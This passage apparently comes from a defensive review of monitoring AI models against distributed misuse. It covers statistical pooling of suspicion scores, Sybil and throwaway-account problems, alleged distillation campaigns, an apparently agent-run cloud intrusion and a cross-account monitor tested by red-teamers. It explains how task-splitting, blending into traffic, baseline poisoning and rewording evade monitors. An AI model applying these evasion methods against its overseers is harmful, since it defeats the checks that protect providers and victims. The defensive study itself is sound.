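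If the square-root law carries over to agents, doubling a provider's traffic gives attackers cover for only about 1.4 times as much malicious work. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the law's proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions, and that in other models the hidden amount can grow in direct proportion to the cover. Pooling also gains nothing from parts that look exactly like ordinary work, such as the programming question in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, because each part's shift is zero and any number of them still add up to zero.

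Ker's investigator also has all the pictures on one suspect's computer, an advantage that a provider lacks. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the harder case, in which a few of n scores are shifted and nobody knows which. A plain sum misses the shifted scores if there are fewer than about √n of them, or about 316 in 100,000 transcripts.

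Their alternative, higher criticism, builds on an idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, although chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism counts how many scores pass a cut-off and compares that count with the number expected by chance, then repeats this for many cut-offs. It raises an alarm if the largest discrepancy, measured in standard deviations, is big enough.

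Donoho and Jin proved that, for very large n, this method succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even though it needs no advance knowledge of how many scores are shifted or by how much. Near the limit of what is detectable, it can show that some scores are shifted without showing which ones. Below that limit, every test fails. For sixteen shifted scores among 100,000, their formula, which is only a rough guide at this size, puts the limit at a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations each. The parts in the example shift by 1, so no test that used only the scores could reliably detect that an attack was happening.

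### Adding up over time: slow password guessing

A defender who can't tell which sources belong together can sometimes add up everything that happens to one target. Security engineers took this approach to password guessing after attackers learned to spread their guesses over many machines. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from different addresses. The usual defence blocked any address that failed too often, but these addresses stayed below the limit. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a network of hijacked machines that kept breaking into servers this way for several years.

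In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson studied eight years of logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a research site with more than 4,000 users and 2,000 servers. They first removed the sources that a simple limit on failures would catch. Then they divided the remaining logins into batches of 100 and counted the failures from all sources in each batch.

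Their detector keeps a cumulative sum, a running total that grows when failures stay above normal:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − μ − k).

Yₙ is the number of failures in the latest batch, μ is the normal average of 7, and k is an allowance of 5. An ordinary batch lowers the total by 5 on average, but the total can't go below zero, so it usually stays close to it. Javed and Paxson wanted to catch attacks that added ten failures to each batch. Such an attack raises the total by about 5 per batch and passes their alarm level of 20 after five batches, or about a day. According to their model, an alarm level of 30 would delay detection by two batches and make false alarms about 27 times rarer.

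An alarm shows only that something is happening at the site, so a second stage identifies who took part. It excludes people who have logged in successfully before and looks for sources that try the same servers or usernames. The detector raised 99 alarms over the eight years, 9 of them false. The other 90 came from 35 campaigns with 9,306 attacking machines, and the second stage wrongly flagged only 37 harmless machines. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them.

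These results are impressive, but the researchers did part of the second stage by hand. Nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed, because there was no full list of the real ones. A simpler monitor that counted each source's failures across the whole site would also have detected many of the campaigns.

The laboratory also had two advantages over a model provider. All the guesses landed on its own servers, so it already had the records it needed to combine. Each wrong guess also left a failed login, however slowly the attacker worked. Later researchers looked for other signs that sources belong together. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reasoned that attackers would probably run the same software on all their machines, and tried to recognise campaigns by that software.

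### When scores are not independent

Pooling depends on random errors cancelling out, which they do only if they are independent. Login failures are not independent, because some users are more careless than others, and someone who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. If failures were independent, an average of 7 per 100 logins would have a standard deviation of about 2.6, but Javed and Paxson measured 4.2.

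Javed and Paxson allowed for this within each batch, but their model still seems to have underestimated false alarms. It predicted one per 3,720 batches, or about four in eight years at five batches a day, although the paper gives sixteen. When they ran the detector on data from which they had removed the attackers, it raised twelve. Perhaps successive batches were not independent either.

Even a weak correlation between scores makes pooling much less effective. If every pair of scores in the sixteen-step example has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum rises from 4 to 6.3. A provider that keeps its old threshold then gets false alarms on 7 percent of harmless groups instead of 1 percent. If it raises the threshold to return to 1 percent, it catches the attack 58 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. Adding more records doesn't solve the problem, because at this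 correlation the attack can't shift the sum by more than about 3.2 standard deviations, however many of its steps are included.

A small error that all the scores share is worse still. Suppose news of a software flaw leads many customers to check their own systems, and the average harmless score rises by 0.1. This hardly affects a monitor of single transcripts, but the sum of 1,600 harmless transcripts rises by 4 standard deviations, as much as the undivided attack. Ker found that with some kinds of photograph, a slight bias in the estimates caused a great many false alarms in the pooled tests. He also found that pooling helps less when the detector occasionally makes very large errors. With errors like those of the program he tested, averaging sixteen pictures would improve the signal by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 4.

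### Pooling on real traffic

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested pooling on real conversations with a chatbot. The attackers were trying to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers through many accounts. This aim differs from breaking into a network but poses the same problem for a monitor. Khilar placed fifty colluding accounts in each week's traffic, and the detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics moved together. On 17 weeks of data not used to design the detectors, the best one caught simple campaigns every week, with false alarms in about 2 percent of harmless weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. Higher criticism did no better, and it raised false alarms in 7.5 percent of weeks instead of the intended 1 percent.

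However, the fifty accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of the traffic, far more than a real provider could expect. In a test with larger populations, Khilar reduced the colluders' share from 20 percent to 0.5 percent, and one detector's catch rate fell from 100 percent to zero. This was because the detector no longer selected the right accounts to score; the true group would still have scored above the threshold at every population size. Khilar found no usable detector for shares of 2.5 percent or less, and sixteen accounts among 100,000 are only 0.016 percent.

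The method did much better when other evidence had already exposed some of the accounts. Given 30 percent of the colluders, it found 96 to 100 percent of them, though Khilar also gave it the size of the campaign and an ideal threshold, which a real provider would not have.

Ordinary users also do similar things at the same time, for example when hundreds of students face the same homework deadline. To be noticed, a campaign has to look more unusual than any of these innocent groups in the same week. In Khilar's tests, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80 percent of weeks. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, so thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, later gave false alarms in 12 percent of harmless weeks instead of 1 percent.

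### Attackers who adapt, and steps that stay visible

Attackers can respond to pooling by blending in with ordinary traffic or by gradually distorting the baseline that a monitor learns from. Both weakened every detector that Khilar built, and distorting the baseline cut the best detector's catch rate from 98 to 32 percent. But blending in also reduced the benefit to the attacker. The campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42 percent of the benefit of an undisguised one, as measured by how much a small model learned from the answers. That figure comes from one model and one mathematics test, so the loss could be quite different for other aims.

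If the disguise leaves any average difference from ordinary traffic, it only delays detection. For independent weekly scores, the best sequential test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and D measures how far the attack's scores differ from ordinary ones. When the scores are normally distributed and the attack shifts them by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. With α at 1 percent, a shift of one standard deviation takes about nine weeks to detect, and a shift of 0.4 takes more than a year. Waiting may be acceptable against a campaign that copies a model over many months, but if a break-in is over in a day, the accumulated scores can only help the investigation afterwards.

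The sixteen-step example probably understates the monitor's chances in one respect. It makes every step equally faint, but the steps that touch the actual target are harder to disguise than the rest. If one of the sixteen steps scored 3 standard deviations above the average no matter how the attacker described it, a standard monitor would catch that step 75 percent of the time, with the same 1,000 false alarms. Catching it would also give the provider a target to search for in its other transcripts.

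When a group includes harmless records, a monitor can limit the noise from lower scores by counting only the highest ones. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor does this by adding up the few largest scores in a group of similar transcripts. It caught more attacks than a standard monitor did, but its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased.

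## Throwaway identities and short-lived credentials

A shared account name is the simplest way for a provider to link two transcripts, and an attacker who abandons each account after one use removes that link. Security engineers call such an account an ephemeral identity. They use similar terms for short-lived credentials and sandboxes, which are ordinary good practice, so a defender needs to know what each one hides and from whom.

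### Accounts, credentials and sandboxes

A throwaway account or address hides its user from both the provider and the victim, because neither can easily link it to one they banned earlier. But many of these users reach a model through a proxy service, a reseller that forwards their requests through its own accounts and can read everything they send and receive. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, resellers of access to Claude often save these conversations, and some sell them to AI companies as training data.

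A short-lived credential is a digital pass that expires within minutes or hours. Companies issue them to their staff and software so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one. The issuer knows which program received each pass, but an investigator without the issuer's records can be confused, because one program may appear in the victim's logs under dozens of passes. The issuer can prevent this by keeping its records or by issuing credentials that carry a delegation chain.

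Engineers run agents in short-lived sandboxes to limit the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent, and the operator deletes each sandbox when the agent finishes its job. Deletion destroys any files and logs that nobody copied out, which hides the agent's work from later investigators, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. The cloud host's rental records and the model provider's transcripts may survive.

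Only throwaway accounts and addresses give an attacker a new name. A defender who treated all three as suspicious would flag most well-run companies.

### One party, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that no large system can realistically prevent one participant from posing as many unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Douceur studied peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store one another's files without a central operator. A user keeps copies on several machines in case some fail or turn out to be hostile. If one hostile machine poses as all of them, which Douceur named the Sybil attack, the user has only one copy and doesn't know it.

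Douceur's argument starts from the premise that a computer can learn little about strangers it knows only through messages. Two strangers can prove they are distinct only by doing something one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. In Douceur's version, the solver searches for numbers that a scrambling function turns into a result ending in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of solving the puzzle, but checking the answer still takes one calculation.

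The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's computing power can solve at least ρ puzzles at once and claim ρ identities. If the weakest participant has a phone and the attacker has servers a thousand times as powerful, the attacker can claim a thousand identities. This limit holds only if everyone has to solve their puzzles at the same time. If the puzzles come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same servers for each and claim an unlimited number of identities.

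Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q participants to vouch for it, q colluding attackers can vouch for as many invented names as they like. If the honest participants don't coordinate the times of their tests, a single weak attacker can also present a different name to each group of q. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, that gives the attacker 100 identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the problem and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still to test participants' resources.

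An AI provider is better placed than Douceur's computers because it is the central authority for its own accounts and can demand proof of identity before opening one. But that proof usually comes from an outside party, such as a bank or a telephone company. Douceur warned that people often overlook a system's dependence on outside authorities. For example, one storage network told machines apart partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed change in how machines get addresses would have removed much of that protection.

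His point about timing also applies to AI companies. If four providers check the same passport separately, each can correctly conclude that it has a real customer, but the customer then has four accounts that nobody has connected.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how a community can cooperate when its members can change their names freely. In each round of their model, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators each get a payoff of 1. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the members.

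If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating. If members can freely take new names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. One way to prevent this is to let established members cheat newcomers some of the time, so that a cheat loses more by starting again than they gain by cheating once.

The paper's formulas show that newcomers bear the loss. If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings. The community as a whole still gets about 95 percent of the benefit of full cooperation. But an honest newcomer's average payoff in the first round is slightly below zero, while an established member's average payoff per round is slightly above 1.

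Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than always distrusting newcomers. Distrusting them only in the round after someone cheats, for example, would make little difference, because in a large community someone cheats by mistake in almost every round.

AI providers impose dues of their own, such as low usage limits or extra checks for new accounts. The theory suggests that honest newcomers will always bear some of this burden as long as new identities are easy to get. Dues deter misbehavior by members who want to stay and enjoy better treatment later. They may not deter a worker in a distributed attack, which may need its account for only one small job and would then have no use for the privileges of an established customer.

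### The distillation campaigns

The largest documented use of throwaway accounts against an AI provider was for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, rather than for a break-in. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns broke its regional restrictions and terms of service.

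The requests in these campaigns resembled one another, and the alleged harm came from their number, so the campaigns were not split tasks like the sixteen-step theft. They are useful evidence on the separate question of whether many names can hide one user.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
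| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request, as opposed to its text. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Some of this evidence, such as a shared payment method or traffic that rises and falls at the same times, links accounts even if they are under different names. Other evidence, such as the staff profiles, points to the organisation behind them. An operation can easily create new names, but it has a limited number of ways to pay, and its staff and goals don't change with each account.

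The text of the requests also helped. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might write. But the campaigns sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be weak evidence on its own, because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

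The accounts mostly belonged to proxy services, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Shared infrastructure is therefore ambiguous evidence, since two accounts may have the same reseller but entirely different users. For example, according to the September report, some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

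Finding the accounts did not stop the campaigns for long. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The September report describes new campaigns by seven companies, including all three from February. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them individually.

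In one of the later cases, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It used 5,380 accounts, so each sent only about six requests a day. Even the text of the requests would have looked innocent, because it came from real people doing real work. A monitor looking for unnatural prompts or heavy use would have found little evidence, although the network of accounts still revealed the operation.

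All of this is Anthropic's own account. The February post lists kinds of evidence but includes no addresses, payment records or logs for outsiders to check. Anthropic also sells a competing product, and it argued in the same post for restricting chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) accordingly reported the claims as allegations.

The figures also depend on what the investigators count as one campaign. In a June letter to US lawmakers, described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. The September report gives over 151 million exchanges between May and July but mentions far fewer accounts. The periods overlap only partly, which may explain some of the difference.

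The US government has since backed the main accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named all three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in their joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This is important support, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to a Taiwanese news report on the September claims, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations baseless. Alibaba had not answered the state-owned Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese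 AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but Tian's objection leaves open whether the accounts were fraudulent and who controlled them.

### Eleven addresses in 22 seconds

An attacker can also change network addresses during a break-in. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in an exposed programming tool and found two cloud credentials on the machine. The attacker used them to fetch a key to a gateway server, and from there copied an internal database.

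The attacker made twelve requests for stored secrets in 22 seconds, from eleven addresses. The attacker then opened eight sessions on the gateway from six addresses and took the whole database in under two minutes. A cloud service sent the requests through whichever of its many locations was convenient. A defence that counted requests per address would have counted only one or two from each, too few to raise an alarm.

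But the attacker had only two cloud credentials for the twelve requests, and all eight gateway sessions used the same key. The changing addresses hid the connection only from a defender who sorted the records by address, since sorting by credential would have grouped the gateway sessions immediately. The addresses also belonged to one cloud service, although blocking the whole service would have cut off its legitimate users too.

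Clark concludes that an AI agent ran the later part of the intrusion. The commands included a stray planning note, and their output was trimmed and labelled as if for another program to read. The attacker also guessed at the contents of a database it had never seen. Each sign could have another explanation, as Clark partly concedes, but together they make a reasonable case. The number of agents can't be inferred from the number of addresses, since one program can send its requests through many locations.

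The case also shows that short-lived credentials can hinder an attacker, though they are not a complete defence. By Clark's timeline, the attacker first used a stolen cloud credential 48 minutes after leaving the machine where it had been stored. A credential with a shorter lifetime would have expired by then, but the attacker could have gone back for a fresh one or worked faster. The whole intrusion took about 69 minutes on the same timeline, although Clark's summary puts it at under an hour.

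### Making identities costly

Providers can make throwaway identities harder to get by requiring documents, payment, a waiting period or proof that each account belongs to a different person. All of these requirements place some burden on honest users, and none works equally well against a network of 20,000 accounts and an attack that needs only sixteen.

Identity checks are the most direct option. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require a user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but a worker with one innocent-looking job may never seem suspicious enough to be checked.

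The checks can also fail. Uren describes a market in China that supplies forged documents and, where those aren't enough, real people to stand in for the user. The customers include students, academics and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so the market would survive even if distillation stopped. Access through it costs as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Some of that discount comes from selling users' conversations and from passing off cheaper models as better ones, so it doesn't directly measure the cost of a false identity, but it suggests that existing checks haven't made false identities expensive.

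Checking everyone's identity would catch more false accounts but reduce privacy, because a provider that knows each customer's legal name can attach it to every question they ask. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised diseases among those who have good reasons to avoid this. People without accepted documents would lose access.

A fee or deposit doesn't require anyone to give a name, but it is hardest on people with little money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, no single fee can admit poor members and also deter wealthy ones from cheating. Members stay for ten rounds on average, and a poor member gains at most 10 from joining, so a fee above 10 keeps that person out. A wealthy member gains 1 by cheating once but feels a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor member does, so the fee has to be above 100 to prevent cheating.

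A refundable deposit seems fairer, because honest customers get their money back. But the provider has to hold it for as long as the account is open, or an attacker can use the same money for one account after another, just as Douceur's attacker reuses servers. The provider also has to decide when to keep the money. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 9 percent of the malicious parts and 1 percent of harmless transcripts. If the provider kept a deposit after every alarm, the attacker would lose one or two of its sixteen deposits, and 1,000 of the 100,000 honest customers would lose theirs.

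Providers can instead trust accounts with a long record of payment. This disadvantages new customers and makes old accounts worth stealing. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The account behind such a key has a real owner and may have years of honest use, so checking its history would only make the attacker look more trustworthy.

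Limits on new accounts work best against attackers who need volume. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. With a limit of 50 a day per account, the campaign would have needed about 60,000 accounts to send as many. The same limit would not have affected Moonshot's forwarding, which used six requests per account per day, or a worker with a single step to carry out. However, an honest programmer starting a large project would reach it on the first morning.

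Proof of personhood is meant to limit the number of accounts without revealing who holds them. MIT researchers Ford and Strauss argued that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee can get one online identity. Ford returned to the idea in *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015), written during a protest against Facebook's real-name policy. He agreed with Facebook that people abuse anonymity, but argued that a service could check that a user is a real person without demanding a name.

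Friedman and Resnick described a cryptographic way to give each person a single pseudonym without the issuer learning what it is. It works as if a woman wrote a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and sealed it in an envelope with carbon paper. The issuer checks who she is, confirms that she has not applied before, and signs the outside of the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside, so she can now show others a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. She should wait before using it, or the issuer could match the new pseudonym to the latest applicant.

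Under such a system, an attacker would have to run all sixteen workers under one pseudonym. The provider could then add up the evidence from the sixteen transcripts and, in the numerical example, would regain its 95 percent chance of catching the attack. However, Friedman and Resnick's scheme gives each person a separate pseudonym in each "arena", so nobody can follow a person from one arena to another. If every AI provider is its own arena, the attacker can give four steps to each of four providers, and each provider would then have about a 37 percent chance of raising an alarm. Treating all providers as one arena would let them combine the evidence, but it would also let them compile a record of everything a person does with AI.

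A permanent pseudonym also makes errors more serious. A customer who loses an ordinary account by mistake can open another, but losing a once-in-a-lifetime identifier shuts them out for good unless they can appeal. People can also lend or sell their pseudonyms, as the stand-ins in Uren's account already do with their faces. The scheme would at least limit each seller to one sale per arena. It would be hard to quietly recruit the 20,000 willing people needed for a network of 20,000 accounts, but the sixteen-step theft would need only sixteen people.

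## Linking accounts and sessions that belong together

Identity checks and fees are unlikely to stop an attacker who needs only sixteen accounts, so a provider also has to work out which accounts are acting together. Linking accounts requires less than attribution, because the provider doesn't have to identify the attacker. If forty accounts send requests in a fixed rotation, the provider can be almost certain that one program controls them all without knowing who runs it.

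*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found groups like this in three hours of anonymised records from Chutes, an open platform that runs AI models. In one of those hours, 46 accounts made about 185 to 190 requests each, nearly all to the same model, and the timing fitted a program that hands requests to each account in turn. Chance would almost never produce such equal counts. But Khilar could not see who ran the accounts, and on a platform of this kind the arrangement may have been legitimate.

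A provider can act on linked accounts without knowing who runs them, for example by adding up the evidence from all forty accounts or by suspending them together. In *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, Stanley draws this point from the experience of fraud investigators, who rarely catch a ring from a single suspicious event. They hypothesize that certain events are coordinated, assign a confidence level to that hypothesis, and revise it as new events arrive.

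### How the cross-account monitor works

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while traffic is flowing. It handles each new request as follows.

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster. A cluster is a group of similar earlier requests, which may come from any account.
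4. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
5. The cluster stores the request with its score, drops duplicates and ranks its entries from most to least suspicious.
6. If the request's own score is high, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it. All other requests go through.

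The routing rule in the third and fourth steps is short. Let e be the vector of the new request, M the number of clusters so far, and cⱼ the centre of cluster j. The nearest cluster, j*, is

j* = the j from 1 to M that makes ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ largest.

The inner product ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The request starts a new cluster if ⟨e, cⱼ*⟩ is less than τ, the routing threshold. If τ is too high, the parts of one attack end up in separate clusters, but if it is too low, they are grouped with so many unrelated requests that the attack is hard to detect, as in the earlier example of sixteen accounts in a pool of 1,600.

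The program decides whether a cluster has enough evidence by adding up the cluster's k highest scores and comparing the sum with a threshold that the researchers set on separate data. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score. With made-up values of k = 5 and a threshold of 2.5, five requests that each score 0.5 would trigger a review, although a standard monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would pass all of them. The researchers told the second model to give more weight to suspicious steps that recur in several sessions than to those repeated within one.

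The cost of handling a request is

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC.

O(·) means "grows in proportion to", ignoring constant factors. The O(1) term is the computation for the standard monitor, which doesn't depend on how much traffic came before. Comparing the request with M centres takes dM operations, where d is the length of the vectors, and sorting the results takes about M log M. C is the computation needed to call the second model, and q is 1 if the program calls it and 0 if not.

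The method saves work by comparing each request with cluster centres. Comparing it with all N earlier transcripts would take dN operations, and regrouping all the traffic every time would take dN². With a million transcripts in 5,000 clusters, comparing the centres takes one two-hundredth of the work of searching every transcript. In the tests, about 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the second model.

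### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues ran their distributed attack on 50 hacking tasks. They mixed the workers' conversations with recordings of agents doing ordinary programming and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if even one request was refused.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
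|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor was moderately better in both settings, but it still missed a third of the attacks when there were a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. The figures are better evidence that recall fell for both monitors than that the cross-account monitor's advantage narrowed, and the false-positive rates differ between the two settings.

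The cross-account monitor also caught attacks sooner. Brown and colleagues counted the attacker's turns before the first refusal. At a hundred to one, the 99th percentile, which reflects the slowest detections, was 25.4 turns with the cross-account monitor and 37.2 with the standard one. Missed attacks counted at their full length, so the measure mixes late detection with no detection. The cross-account monitor had 85.0 percent recall at this setting and refused 4.30 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01 percent to reach the same recall. Even 25 turns may be too many, since an attacker could finish the sixteen-step theft in that time if each step took one turn.

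There are reasons to expect different results on a real service. The harmless traffic came from public collections of agent recordings, which probably contain fewer odd but innocent requests than real customers make. All the attacks came from one system the researchers built, so its workers may resemble one another more than those of an attacker with other tools would. The policy was also simpler than a provider's would be. It forbade every exploitation task, and the researchers acknowledge that it could block legitimate security work.

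Recall in these tests also doesn't measure how well the monitor linked accounts. One refusal was enough to count as a success, whether the monitor had correctly grouped all the attacker's accounts or only two of them.

### Fifteen thousand refusals a day

With a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse something in 15,000 of them. If ten distributed attacks were hidden in that traffic and the monitor caught 65.8 percent, it would disrupt nearly 2,300 harmless conversations for each attack it caught. A programmer who starts ten conversations a day would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day, assuming the errors are independent.

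Human review of 15,000 cases at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours, or a day's work for about 156 people. A provider that could tolerate only 100 wrongful refusals a day would need a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, roughly 150 times lower, and would have to accept lower recall.

Attacks may also be much rarer in real use than in the harder test, where about one conversation in a hundred was harmful. That ratio would mean around 10,000 harmful conversations a day on a service with a million. If the true number is far smaller, each cluster would contain many more harmless conversations that resemble attacks than it did in the tests.

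Stanley recommends graded, reversible responses, which reduce the harm done by false alarms. Clusters that look only somewhat suspicious might face an extra verification step, slower service or closer logging, while clearer cases would face stronger measures. A mild response suits a first alarm better than refusal does, but it also gives an attacker more time.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

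Six red-teamers, all among the paper's authors, spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They knew how the monitor worked, could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments of their own requests on a dashboard, and could wipe the monitor's memory and start again.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could cause the embedding model to scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. They changed the program to consider a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

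Some of the attacks tried to deceive the second model with misleading text, and the monitor caught these in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82 percent. It also caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker split a task within one conversation. For distributed attacks, the paper reports no total, only that the monitor refused harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

The researchers unexpectedly saw the same trend with ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to get past a safeguard tend to reuse variants of whatever nearly worked, even after they switch accounts, and the variants fall into the same clusters. This may be the most practical result of the exercise, since a provider probably sees far more repeated jailbreaks than carefully distributed attacks. But six people who share tools and ideas are likely to repeat themselves more than unconnected attackers would. Brown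 and colleagues also concede that someone who works very hard to disguise each part can still hide evidence and complete some of a task.

### Better scores and better groups

Both stages of the monitor used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, while the workers it monitored ran on the much newer GPT-5.2. A provider could build a better monitor today. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that reads the deployed model's internal activity as it processes each word fragment. The classifier detected 93.1 percent of harmful sections of agent transcripts, compared with 72.7 percent for a monitor that ran the language model Kimi K3 on the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5 percent of harmless transcripts in a validation set.

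Such a classifier could replace the standard monitor in the first step and make the scores added up for each cluster more reliable. It would still have the limit that Hu and Wang proved for monitors of single transcripts. Alfano and colleagues' test measured harmful sections, and a well-split attack may contain few of them.

Grouping is harder to improve. Embedding models place texts together when they have similar wording or subjects, but the parts of one project can be about quite different subjects. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They retrained a small embedding model on questions from known split tasks so that it would place questions together when they served the same hidden goal.

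The researchers then hid 2,005 such questions among 50,000 real chatbot queries. For 95.7 percent of the hidden questions, the closest match the retrained model found belonged to the same task, compared with 88.2 percent before retraining. The volume of unrelated traffic was therefore not much of an obstacle. Similar questions from other tasks caused more difficulty, and when the researchers added five of them for each question they were testing, the retrained model's success rate fell to 77.2 percent.

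In the hardest version of the test, the five models that Liao and colleagues compared found a correct closest match for only 51 to 62 percent of questions from harmful tasks, but for 88 to 96 percent of those from harmless ones. Providers care mostly about the harmful tasks, so the overall averages overstate how useful the models would be to them.

Finding more of the related questions helped the model that made the final judgement. Qwen3-8B recognised 52 percent of harmful tasks with one retrieved question beside the new one, and 74 percent with five. Liao and colleagues worked with questions and answers, so it is not yet known whether the same training would group the actions of agents, which at least share a target.

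### Linking by results, habits and timing

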